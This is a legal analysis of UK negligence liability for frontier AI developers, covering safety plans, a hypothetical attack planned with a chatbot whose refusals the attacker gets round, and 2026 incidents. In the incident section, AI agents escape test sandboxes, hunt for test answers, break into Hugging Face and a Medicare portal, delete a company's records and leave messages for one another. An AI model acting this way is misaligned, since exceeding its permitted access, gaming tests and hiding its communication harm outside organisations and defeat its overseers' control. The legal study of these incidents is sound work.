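# Liability of frontier AI developers for critical harm under UK law, and defences based on reasonable care

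## Critical harm, fault and the burden of proof

Liability is a legal obligation to make good harm that someone else has suffered. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If one of their models contributes to mass casualties or very large economic damage, whether the developer has to pay depends on what kind of fault the law requires and which side has to prove it. Under some American bills, it would also depend on whether the developer had a safety plan, a written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks.

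The United Kingdom has no statute on liability for AI. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) describes a framework of general legislation and existing regulators, in areas such as data protection, product safety and online safety. It also reports that ministers have left open the possibility of further rules for advanced AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's AI safety arrangements.

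People who want compensation must therefore rely on contract or tort. A contract binds those who agreed to it, while tort, the law of civil wrongs, imposes duties without any agreement. The most important tort for AI is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care where the law requires it. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the July 2026 statement of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert panel whose views do not bind the courts, makes the same division between contract and tort. Between companies that supply AI to one another, contract is the main and often the only basis for a claim, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026).

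Anyone outside those contracts has to claim in tort. The modern law of negligence grew out of such a case, Donoghue v Stevenson (1932), in which a woman said she fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone. The House of Lords held that the manufacturer could still owe her a duty of care.

That case came from Scotland, and Scottish courts still approach negligence much as English courts do. But Scotland has its own law of contract and of civil wrongs (known as delict), and Northern Ireland has its own courts and some of its own statutes. Northern Ireland's law on defective products may soon diverge further, since the European Union's new product liability law will "seemingly apply" there, according to the law firm CMS. "English law" is the usual shorthand for the law of England and Wales.

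### The supply chain

An AI system often passes through several companies before it harms anyone. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which proposes law reform for England and Wales, gives the example of a diagnostic system. A healthcare provider hires a software company to build the system. The software company obtains a general-purpose model from a frontier AI developer, trains it further on medical data (fine-tuning), and arranges for the software around it. The provider's doctors then use the system to treat patients.

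Here the software company is the application developer. The healthcare provider is the deployer, the business that uses the system, and its doctors are the users. The patient has a relationship with the hospital but none with the companies further up the chain. A pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot has no relationship with anyone in the chain and is fully a bystander. British legal writing tends to call the frontier AI developer a "foundation model developer" and bystanders "affected third parties".

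Some chains are shorter. A company that trains a model and offers it to the public as a chatbot is frontier AI developer, application developer and deployer at once. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) distinguishes between systems that a company builds in-house, systems that use another company's model through an application programming interface (a connection between two pieces of software), and systems that a supplier builds or fine-tunes for one customer.

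The legal difficulty is that the company closest to the victim may have the least influence over the design. In the medical example, the hospital can stop using the system at any time but had little say in how the model works. The frontier AI developer made many of the important design choices but does not know the patient. The Law Commission thinks it might be possible to identify who is potentially liable under existing law, but finds the duties of each company in the chain currently unclear.

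### Critical harm

Several American bills on frontier AI set special rules for the worst outcomes, which they call critical harm. They set a threshold, for example 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, and usually require that the model caused or materially helped to cause the harm. The bill's own duties or protections apply to harm above the threshold, while ordinary law covers harm below it.

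UK law has no category of "critical harm". One misdiagnosed patient and ten thousand people poisoned because of the same fault would all sue under the same rules. English law does, however, distinguish between kinds of harm. Claimants can recover for death, injury and damage to their property much more readily than for pure economic loss, which is money lost without any injury to them or damage to their property. A claimant may therefore be compensated for a broken leg but not for the loss of a billion pounds. A UK statute with a special rule for catastrophes would need its own definition of them, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds at the top of its list of gaps.

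### Degrees of fault

Strict liability is the least demanding standard for a claimant, who need not show any fault. It is an exception in English law. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the risk of harm without fault typically "lies where it falls", so the victim bears the loss unless a contract provides otherwise. The exception covers death, personal injury and damage to private property caused by defective products. For AI, that probably means physical products that contain AI.

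Negligence requires proof of carelessness. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's commentary, divides the claim into four elements: the defendant owed a duty of care, its conduct fell below the required standard, this failure caused the loss, and the loss was sufficiently foreseeable.

The Law Commission applies these elements to a hypothetical household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The robot was designed to avoid harming people and had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests, and nobody can find out why it did this time. The injury could still count as foreseeable, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the claimant need not show that anyone could have predicted exactly how it would happen. But if the companies behind the robot took all reasonable precautions, they did not breach their duty, and the infant's claim fails. By the same reasoning,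 a frontier AI developer that took reasonable care already has an answer to a negligence claim, however large the disaster, without needing a special statute.

Recklessness means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. In the Law Commission's example, which concerns a criminal offence, a company lets an AI system write to investors, the system learns that false statements sell more investments, and no employee reads the messages before they go out. To prove recklessness, prosecutors would have to show that the company was aware that the system might send false statements and that running that risk was unreasonable. They would generally also have to find a person inside the company whose state of mind counts as the company's own. A claimant who accused a frontier AI developer of recklessness would need similar evidence, probably from test results and internal messages.

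Intent usually means that the defendant set out to cause the harm. A criminal who uses a model to plan an attack intends harm, but the model's developer almost certainly does not. The UKJT statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues) deals only with non-deliberate harm. Recklessness and intent matter to developers mostly because a legislature may shield a company from claims for carelessness but make an exception for anything worse.

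### Who has to prove what

In a civil case the claimant normally has to prove each element of the claim on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. (Criminal prosecutors must meet a much higher standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt.) If the judge puts the chance that a developer skipped a safety test at 51 per cent, the court treats the skipped test as a fact, but at 50 per cent the claimant has failed to prove it. The side that loses such a tie bears the burden of proof. Defendants bear it for most defences, such as the argument that the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the injury and should reduce the damages.

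The burden of proof is harder for claimants to meet when AI causes the harm. They usually have to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's failure, and the Law Commission points out that this may be difficult if nobody knows why a system produced its output. The frontier AI developer will often hold whatever records exist.

Courts can sometimes ease this problem. A&O Shearman notes that a court can draw inferences or read the claimant's evidence generously where the defendant's failure to keep records contributed to the uncertainty. The "but for" test also has an exception. In Fairchild v Glenhaven (2002), more than one employer had exposed workers to asbestos, and science could not show whose asbestos had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough to prove that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk. Courts have not used that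 exception outside personal injury, so it might help victims of a mass-casualty event but would be a doubtful basis for a claim about financial loss.

### What damages are for

English courts normally set damages to compensate a successful claimant, putting him or her, as far as money can, in the position he or she would have been in without the wrong. The amount does not normally rise with the defendant's blame, so a developer that narrowly missed the standard of care would owe the same for the same injuries as one that ignored safety altogether.

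Since Rookes v Barnard (1964), English courts have allowed exemplary (or punitive) damages only for oppressive conduct by government servants, for wrongs that the defendant calculated would earn more than the compensation payable, and where a statute authorises them. A developer that worked out that paying victims would cost less than delaying a launch might fall within the second category, but the claimants would have to prove the calculation. Scottish courts do not award punitive damages at all. Many American states allow them more freely, so an American bill that protects developers from being sued may take more away from claimants there than the same wording would in England.

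### Four legal effects of a safety plan

A safety plan can be evidence that the developer took care. It can raise a rebuttable presumption of care, which means the court accepts that the developer took care unless the claimant proves otherwise. It can also support a defence that the developer has to prove, or give the developer an immunity, which blocks the claim. People use "safe harbour" for several of these, although their effects are quite different.

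Suppose a water company uses an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to control chemical dosing. One night the agent overrides a safety limit and the water seriously injures 150 people, who sue the frontier AI developer. Everyone accepts that the developer owed them a duty of care and that a fault in the model caused the overdose. The developer's published safety plan had promised a pre-release test for this kind of fault, which the test catches more often than not but sometimes misses. Both sides agree that running the test would have been reasonable care and skipping it would not. One engineer testifies that the team ran it. Another testifies that managers dropped it to meet a launch date. The records fit either account, and the judge finds the two equally likely.

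| Effect of the plan | Who must prove what | Evidence evenly balanced | Developer probably skipped the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | Claimants: the developer skipped the test | Developer wins | Claimants win |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | Claimants: the developer skipped the test | Developer wins | Claimants win |
| Defence of reasonable care | Developer: it ran the test | Claimants win | Claimants win |
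| Immunity for publishing a plan | Developer: it published the plan | Developer wins | Developer wins |

English negligence law currently treats a developer's safety plan as evidence of care. A&O Shearman observes that most established model providers implement extensive safeguards, which may show that they met the standard of care. A plan can also count against the developer, because claimants would have a strong case if they could prove that it skipped a test it had itself described as necessary.

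The presumption doesn't change the results in the table because claimants in negligence already carry the burden of proof. It would matter more if the statute required stronger proof than the balance of probabilities to rebut it, or if another rule had first put the burden on the developer. It might also help a developer when claimants have little evidence beyond the accident itself, since judges sometimes infer carelessness from an accident that does not ordinarily happen without it. Legislatures can also write presumptions that favour claimants. The EU's revised product liability directive, as the law firm Freshfields explains, uses them to help consumers prove that a product was defective or that it caused their injury.

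Under a reasonable-care defence, claimants need only prove that the model's fault injured them. The developer must then prove that it took reasonable care, and it loses on that point if the evidence is evenly balanced. Whether this helps developers depends on the rule it replaces. It helps a company that would otherwise face strict liability, but it leaves a company that would otherwise face an ordinary negligence claim worse off, because the claimants would have had to prove that the company failed to take care. If a legislature added the defence to negligence and left the burden of proof on claimants, very little would change, since a developer that took reasonable care is not negligent anyway.

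If publishing the plan was the only condition for immunity, the dispute about the test is irrelevant, and the developer wins even if its managers admit that they dropped the test. A stricter statute could also require the developer to prove that it followed its plan. If the evidence were evenly balanced, the developer would then lose its immunity, but the claimants would still have to prove ordinary negligence, and the same evidence would not be enough. An exception for recklessness would help them only if they could prove that the managers knew of the danger and unreasonably went ahead. If the immunity covered only critical harm, with a threshold of 100 serious injuries, it would bar negligence claims by the 150 people the water injured, but would not have applied if the water had injured only 60.

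## A criminal uses a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties

Suppose a man uses a chatbot to plan an attack on a crowd in an English city. The frontier AI developer that trained the model also runs the chatbot. The model usually refuses dangerous requests, but over three weeks he finds ways around the refusals. The attack kills 300 people and seriously injures 2,000. He dies too and leaves no money, so the injured and the bereaved sue the developer. Assume they can prove that he would have failed without the model's help, although this would be very hard to prove in a real case.

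None of the victims has a contract with the developer, so they have to claim in negligence. An English court would normally apply English law because the injuries happened in England, even if the developer were American. The hardest part of the claim is showing that the developer owed strangers a duty of care to guard against a crime that somebody else chose to commit. Few AI cases have reached the English courts, so lawyers have turned to the UKJT statement for a prediction.

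### The UKJT statement

*Who pays when AI gets it wrong?* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the panel of LawtechUK, a legal technology initiative, set up the UKJT to promote the use of English law for new technology. The Ministry of Justice supports it, and its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales. Six barristers drafted the statement on AI, and LawtechUK lists eight academics and practitioners they consulted. After a public consultation in January and February 2026, the UKJT published the final 130-page text on 7 July.

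The UKJT's statement is not binding. But Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports that English judges have adopted the UKJT's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, so a court hearing the victims' claim would probably read this one closely.

The UKJT defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists the three features the UKJT has in mind: an unpredictable link between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over the output. The UKJT concludes that existing rules, including contract and negligence, can deal with harm from such systems, and that England needs no new liability regime. Matthew Lavy, who chaired the drafting committee, accepts that some situations "may throw up difficulties".

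### Finding a duty in a new situation

In Caparo v Dickman (1990), a company bought shares in another company, relying on its audited accounts, and then sued the auditors. For years many lawyers and judges drew from the case a three-part test for a duty of care. The harm had to be foreseeable, the two sides had to have a close enough relationship ("proximity"), and it had to be fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty.

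The UK Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018). Two officers had tried to arrest a suspected drug dealer in a busy shopping street. In the struggle, the men knocked over Elizabeth Robinson, a frail 76-year-old passer-by, and fell on top of her. The Court of Appeal thought that the three-part test applied to every negligence claim and found that the police owed her no duty. The Supreme Court held that the ordinary rules on carelessly causing physical injury already covered the case, because the officers had injured her by something they did.

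A court now starts with earlier decisions. If they settle whether a duty exists, it follows them and does not ask again whether a duty would be fair. If the situation is new, it looks for the closest analogies, extends the law in small steps and weighs the reasons for and against a duty.

The victims would rely on the established rule in Donoghue v Stevenson that a manufacturer that carelessly sells a dangerous product owes a duty to the people it injures. The developer would reply that ginger beer with a snail in it can make someone ill on its own, whereas the model harmed nobody until a criminal used it. A court would probably accept that this difference matters and turn to the cases about harm caused by third parties.

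### Liability for somebody else's crime

In general, nobody has a legal duty to protect others from harm by third parties. In Smith v Littlewoods (1987), a company bought a disused cinema in Scotland, planning to demolish it, and left it empty. Young people broke in and started a fire that spread to neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the company was not liable, because it had not known that intruders were lighting fires there and an empty cinema was not an obvious fire hazard.

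The rule is part of a wider distinction between making matters worse and failing to help. In the UK Supreme Court's *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), police went to an accident on black ice, put up a warning sign, then took it down and left. About twenty minutes later, another driver skidded on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car, and both men died. The court held that the police owed Tindall no duty because they had left the road no more dangerous than they found it. The full judgment contrasts two fires from the 1990s. A fire brigade that turned off a building's sprinklers, which let the fire destroy it, was liable, but one that could not find enough working hydrants to save a chapel was not.

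Much therefore depends on how the victims describe what the developer did. If they say that it failed to stop the attacker, it resembles the fire brigade without water, but if they say that it gave him help he did not have before, it looks more like the brigade that turned off the sprinklers. The second description seems more accurate for a model that the developer built, released and ran, but it does not settle whether the developer is liable, because the attacker still had to decide to kill.

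Courts have made exceptions to the general rule, and the victims would try to fit within at least one of them.

The clearest example of control is Home Office v Dorset Yacht (1970). Young offenders on a training exercise escaped while the officers in charge of them slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care because its officers had custody of the offenders. A developer does not have that kind of control over its customers.

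Assumed responsibility is harder still for the victims to establish, because it usually requires the defendant to have taken responsibility for a person's safety and that person to have relied on it. Nobody in the crowd had relied on the developer. The UKJT thinks a company that sends out software updates to deal with risks is more likely to have assumed a duty, and cites Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association (2023). In that case, the Court of Appeal held it arguable that cryptocurrency software developers owed fiduciary duties (duties of loyalty) to owners who said that thieves had taken their coins. According to A&O Shearman, the reasoning was that the developers exercised control by updating the code. But those owners depended on the software to hold their property, while the people in the crowd may never have used the chatbot.

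The victims' remaining argument is that the developer created a source of danger. In Attorney General of the British Virgin Islands v Hartwell (2004), the police gave an unsuitable probationary officer access to a gun. He left his post, fired the gun in a bar and injured a tourist. The Privy Council, whose decisions are persuasive in England but do not normally bind its courts, held the police authorities liable for entrusting him with the weapon. The victims would rely on this case because the duty extended to the public. The developer would answer that it knew nothing about this customer and that its model, unlike a gun, was not made to be a weapon.

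*Hamida Begum (on behalf of MD Khalil Mollah) v Maran (UK) Ltd* (2021), a Court of Appeal case, may be closer to the release of a model. An English shipbroker arranged the sale of an old oil tanker for more than $16 million. The high price and the small amount of fuel on board suggested that the buyer would send it to Bangladesh, where workers demolish ships by hand on the beach, without cranes or harnesses. One of them, Mohammed Khalil Mollah, fell to his death, and his widow sued the broker. She argued that it had exposed him to danger by selling the ship to a buyer who would have it broken up there.

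The Court of Appeal refused the broker's request to throw the claim out before trial. It found the claim arguable but called it "an unusual extension" of existing law, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The widow had not yet proved that the broker owed a duty. Heppinstall (2021) points out in *Court of Appeal refuses to strike out novel foreign ship breaking yard* that her claim might also have come too late.

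Even so, *Begum* would help the victims early in the case. The developer would almost certainly ask a judge to dismiss their claim without a trial, and courts are reluctant to do that where the law is still developing. In *Tindall*, however, the courts ended the widow's claim before trial because the facts as alleged were clear and the law was settled. If the victims' claim survived, the developer would have to hand over relevant internal documents and might prefer to settle.

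### Knives and models

The UKJT thinks it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a source of danger. The developer would have to have known that its model could cause certain types of harm if misused, and to have released it without suitable safeguards. The UKJT expects such cases to be rare. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes it as saying that a developer is unlikely to be liable "unless the AI in question was obviously dangerous", or unless the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The circumstances would have to be more extreme for a more general-purpose model.

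The UKJT legal statement compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some customers will stab people but is not generally liable when they do. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) calls the example "somewhat extreme". A&O Shearman objects that misuse of an AI model could have far more serious and widespread consequences than misuse of a knife, but still expects successful claims to be very rare, partly because English courts are reluctant to recognise a duty to an indeterminate class of people.

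The point about scale is a good one, but it may not establish the duty of care that the victims need. English courts usually consider how serious an injury could be when they decide how much care was reasonable, and that question arises only after they have found a duty. In a new kind of case, a judge could also treat the possible deaths as a reason to recognise a duty. The developer would then argue that the amount it might have to pay in damages is a reason not to. The concern about liability to an indeterminate class is strongest in claims for financial loss, and *Hartwell* suggests that it need not defeat a claim for physical injury.

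Besides the difference in scale, the comparison is weak because a developer has more control over its product than a knife manufacturer does. A manufacturer cannot make a knife that works only for lawful purposes, and it has no contact with the knife after the sale. The developer in this example trained its model to refuse some requests, and the model answered every question the attacker asked while running on the developer's own computers. It is also not obvious that general usefulness should protect a developer so strongly, since a hardware shop that sold explosives to anyone who asked would be just as dangerous if it also sold paint.

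But most of what the model does is harmless, and a duty covering every crime committed with its help would be unworkable. The victims' best argument is the narrower one that the developer knew of one exceptional danger, could have reduced it, and released the model without taking reasonable steps to do so.

### The developer's own risk rating

The UKJT doubts that frontier AI developers will often owe a duty, because a general-purpose model has so many uses that it may be difficult to show that a particular one was foreseeable. But Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, notes that on the UKJT's view a developer may owe a duty where a foreseeable use causes foreseeable harm. He gives the example of Raine v OpenAI, a California case in which the claimants allege that ChatGPT contributed to a user's suicide and that OpenAI should have had measures to protect vulnerable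 users. The attacker's victims are less closely connected to the developer than that user was, since they were not using the chatbot.

A developer's own documents could establish that the attack was foreseeable. Some developers publish ratings of how much a model could help a person carry out an attack. If this developer had rated its model, before release, as able to give significant help to an untrained person who wanted to kill many people, it could hardly argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. The rating would also help to prove the knowledge that the UKJT's "source of danger" case requires.

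Developers sometimes choose a high rating as a precaution. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having established that the model was dangerous enough to require them. A precautionary rating is still good evidence that the developer foresaw the risk, but it is weaker evidence that the model was "obviously dangerous".

However, foresight alone does not create a duty. In Mitchell v Glasgow City Council (2009), a council tenant had repeatedly threatened to kill his neighbour. The council called the tenant to a meeting about his behaviour without warning the neighbour, and the tenant fatally attacked the neighbour soon afterwards. The House of Lords held that the council had no duty to warn the neighbour. So the rating would help the attacker's victims only if they could also show that the developer had created the danger or had enough control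 over it.

Avoiding tests in order to stay ignorant of a model's risks would be a poor defence, since courts commonly ask what a defendant ought to have known as well as what it did know. If other developers test for this kind of misuse, a judge would probably expect this one to do so too. Keeping test results private would not help much once the claim reached the stage at which each side discloses its documents. A&O Shearman similarly argues that a company that avoids software updates in order not to assume a duty may be careless for that very reason, and makes an accident more likely.

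A company's lawyers might still prefer a vaguer public rating, because a frank one gives victims a central piece of evidence before they start a claim and may help them survive an early attempt to dismiss it. But the same document usually describes the safeguards the developer adopted because of the rating, and these are the developer's best evidence that it took care.

### Hosted and open-weight models

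The attacker used a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls. Depending on its privacy commitments, the developer can monitor requests, block answers and close accounts. This brings the developer closer to the UKJT's exception for a person who could have prevented the misuse. The victims' claim would be strongest if the developer's monitoring system had flagged the attacker's conversations and staff had then left the account open for a week. It would be much weaker if nothing the attacker wrote had stood out from millions of ordinary requests.

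The developer could not control the attacker as the officers in *Dorset Yacht* could control the young offenders, but it did control the model. In *Robinson*, the Supreme Court approved a summary by the legal scholars Tofaris and Steel of the exceptions to the general rule against liability for failing to prevent harm. One exception applies where the defendant has "a special level of control" over the source of danger. The police in *Tindall* did not control the source of danger, which was ice on the road.

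An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download a copy, run it privately and modify it, including to remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The developer cannot see what people ask their copies or take the copies back. If the attacker had used such a copy, the developer could not have stopped him once he began, so the victims would have to show that releasing the weights was itself a breach of duty.

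Begum would help the victims here. The shipbroker had no control over the yard in Bangladesh, but the widow's complaint was about the sale. In the same way, the victims could argue that safeguards which users can remove are not "suitable" for a model that the developer itself had rated as dangerous. The developer would point to the benefits of open release for researchers and smaller companies. If somebody else had removed the safeguards before the attacker downloaded his copy, the developer would also argue that its part in the attack was too remote.

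A developer that hosts its model therefore has more opportunities to prevent harm, and is more exposed to a finding of fault if it misses them. It would be odd if the developer could avoid liability by giving up control of a model it knew to be dangerous. A court could avoid that result by using the source-of-danger argument, but no English court has yet used it against a software developer.

### Whether the attacker's decision breaks the chain of causation

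Even if a developer owed a duty and was careless, it could argue that the attacker's decision broke the chain of causation, so that in law the crime, not the developer's carelessness, caused the deaths. A free and deliberate act by a third party often has this effect. According to Freshfields, the UKJT relies mainly on this principle to explain why the knife manufacturer is not liable.

The argument that the criminal's act breaks the chain of causation is much weaker once a court has found a duty to guard against that kind of act. In *Robinson*, the suspect's decision to resist arrest did not break the chain, because the officers had a duty to protect passers-by from that danger. Likewise, if the developer had a duty to take reasonable care to stop people using its model for mass killing, a person's use of it for that purpose would not break the chain. Legal IT Insider's summary of the UKJT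 statement, that misuse by a bad actor breaks the chain and leaves the developer without liability, is therefore too simple, and it omits the UKJT's exceptions.

The chain of causation could still break if the harm had little to do with what made the developer careless. If the developer's only mistake was to weaken a safeguard against fraud, and this accidentally made the model more helpful to the attacker, a court might well decide that mass killing was outside the risk the safeguard was meant to reduce.

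The UKJT takes a much stricter view of harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously, and thinks the developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. If a criminal gives an AI agent a violent goal and leaves it to work out the steps, the case would fall somewhere between misuse and autonomous action. The UKJT regards liability for both as "highly fact-specific", according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), so its statement does not settle which approach a court should take to such a case.

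### Thousands of claimants

The court could use a group litigation order to manage the claims of the 2,000 injured people and the families of the 300 dead together, without holding 2,300 separate trials. The order puts claims that raise common or related issues on a single register. The court can then decide the shared issues first, or try a few test cases, and its rulings on shared issues normally bind everyone on the register. Each person has to opt in by bringing a claim, which is worth the trouble for someone with a serious injury.

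The victims' claims would share the most important issues, which are whether the developer owed them a duty and whether it took reasonable care. The amount each victim lost would differ. A young surgeon who could never work again would normally receive far more than a retired person who made a full recovery.

A representative action, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone with the same interest, does not require people to opt in. In Lloyd v Google (2021), Richard Lloyd tried to bring one for more than four million iPhone users, alleging that Google had secretly tracked their internet use. He sought the same sum for each user without proving what any individual had suffered. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the law he relied on required proof of damage in each case. But the court suggested that a representative could first ask for a declaration that the defendant was liable,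 and individuals could then claim damages.

The attacker's victims could try that two-stage approach, with one survivor asking for a ruling on duty and breach. But the first stage would produce no damages, so it might be hard to fund. Most victims would have large individual claims, so a group litigation order seems more likely.

If the victims won, the developer would probably have to pay all of their damages, even though the attacker was far more to blame. When two wrongdoers cause the same injury, the victim can normally recover the full amount from either. The developer could seek a contribution from the attacker's estate, but the estate has no money. At an average of £250,000 each, 2,300 claims would come to £575 million before legal costs. If the claims failed, many victims would depend on the state's compensation scheme for violent crime, which caps each award at £500,000.

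## An AI agent breaks into another company's systems

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents (models that use software to carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of outside organisations while their developers were running them. A developer would be unable to argue that a criminal had chosen to cause the harm, as it could after the attack on the crowd.

### The 2026 incidents

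The best documented intrusion affected Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) explains that it was testing its models' hacking ability, with some safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents escaped this environment and searched for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they ran code inside Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public, OpenAI found evidence linking its models to it.

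The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic's model, Claude, was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In one exercise, Claude attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In another, it published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, and added that Claude had deleted some of the real company's records.

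In the Australian case, an OpenAI model was researching healthcare costs, not undergoing a hacking test, when it entered non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* dates the access to 18 June and OpenAI's notice to 10 September. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted access to aggregate statistics and internal file names, while Australia's prime minister said the model had also written files to a government server. Neither side had found evidence of access to patient records.

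Now suppose that an agent had broken into a British company with servers in Manchester and no contract with the developer.

### Why nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system

Under the rule of vicarious liability, an employer is normally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a human tester at OpenAI had carelessly attacked the Manchester company instead of a practice target, OpenAI would probably be liable for the tester's mistake.

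The company cannot make the same claim about an AI agent. As Mandagere explains, vicarious liability makes one person liable for another person's tort, and an AI system is not a legal person. The company must therefore show that the developer or one of its employees was careless. This will often be possible, because people configure the tests, respond to alerts and decide whether to continue.

Patients and employees are in a better position. A hospital owes its patients a duty that it cannot escape by delegating the work, and an employer owes its staff a similar duty to provide a safe system of work. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UKJT expects a party with such a duty to be liable for harm caused by AI even if its decision to use AI was not negligent. The Manchester company is neither a patient nor an employee, so these duties do not help it.

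A developer would not normally be vicariously liable for an independent contractor. If the mistake were entirely Irregular's, the victim would have to sue Irregular, or show that Anthropic had been careless in choosing Irregular or checking its work. Anthropic has written that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but that describes how it is running its internal review and would not bind it in court.

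### Why autonomy makes developers more exposed

The UKJT expects developers to be more exposed to liability as their systems become more autonomous, according to Pinsent Masons. Developers have less control over each thing a more autonomous system does, but the argument is about whether an agent's choice of target can break the chain of causation, as a criminal's decision often does. Freshfields notes the policy problem that there might not always be anyone who could be held legally responsible.

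The UKJT compares an autonomous AI system to a child. An adult who carelessly leaves a child alone with matches can be liable for the fire, even if the child lit it on purpose. Similarly, a developer that carelessly released an agent could not usually blame the agent.

A developer could still try to rely on the UKJT's exception for unforeseeable acts. OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion unprecedented, and no developer had previously reported a group of its agents doing anything like it. But OpenAI's technical report lists uncontrolled network activity among the risks that its restrictions were meant to address, and a company will struggle to argue that a risk was unforeseeable if it took precautions against it. The argument is even weaker for developers that run similar tests now, because they know about these incidents.

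According to Freshfields, the UKJT's phrase "highly likely" comes from the discussion of causation, so the Manchester company would still have to prove carelessness and a loss of a kind that negligence law compensates.

### What a reasonable developer would have done

The standard of care is objective, so a company that did its honest best can still fall short of what a reasonable developer would have done in the circumstances. A court weighs the likelihood and potential seriousness of the harm against the burden of preventing it, and can also consider the value of the activity. A developer would point out that tests of dangerous abilities help it choose safeguards before release, and that a realistic test sometimes requires turning those safeguards off.

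Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*, which discusses the Hugging Face incident alongside the UKJT statement, expects disputes to depend on whether the company had adequate controls, testing, monitoring and human oversight. OpenAI's technical report contains several facts that a claimant could cite about monitoring. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

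The company's best argument would probably be that a reasonable developer would not have resumed the test until it understood what had happened. OpenAI would reply that it had closed the route it knew about, and that the agents then used a different weakness which nobody had discovered. Both points are fair, but the company's seems stronger, because agents had already escaped once and the potential victims could not protect themselves from a test they did not know about.

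It is also not entirely clear what OpenAI knew. The agents had been leaving messages for one another, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the messages and tried to stop them in early July. The technical report states that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the messages at the time. But if the on-call staff handled the alert carelessly, OpenAI would be vicariously liable for them, whatever its leaders knew.

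OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response, but a court must try to ignore hindsight. In Roe v Minister of Health (1954), an anaesthetic paralysed two patients because disinfectant had seeped into it through invisible cracks in its glass containers. The Court of Appeal found no negligence because nobody had known of that danger when the accident happened in 1947. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that an OpenAI executive apologised to Australian MPs and described new safety measures. Under the Compensation Act 2006, which applies in England and Wales, an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence.

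The Anthropic incidents are a simpler case because no agent had to break out of anything. Anthropic wrote that checking every route to the internet before the exercises began and monitoring the exercises as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Checking that the environment was sealed would have been a small burden compared with the harm a hacking agent could do. Anthropic's best defence would be that it reasonably relied on a specialist, but a judge might well think it should have tested something so important itself.

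### Industry practice and the safety plan

Developers would also want to show that they did what other developers do. The best-known authority is Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957), in which a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. In Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997), the House of Lords added that a court can reject expert opinion that a practice is proper if that opinion has no logical basis.

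It is unclear whether a court would treat AI development as a profession under the Bolam test, and a handful of companies is a small body of opinion. Anthropic describes turning off cyber safeguards during hacking tests as standard, and OpenAI does it too. But Anthropic also accepts that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. So even if Bolam applied, the common practice would not support a developer that failed to contain the test.

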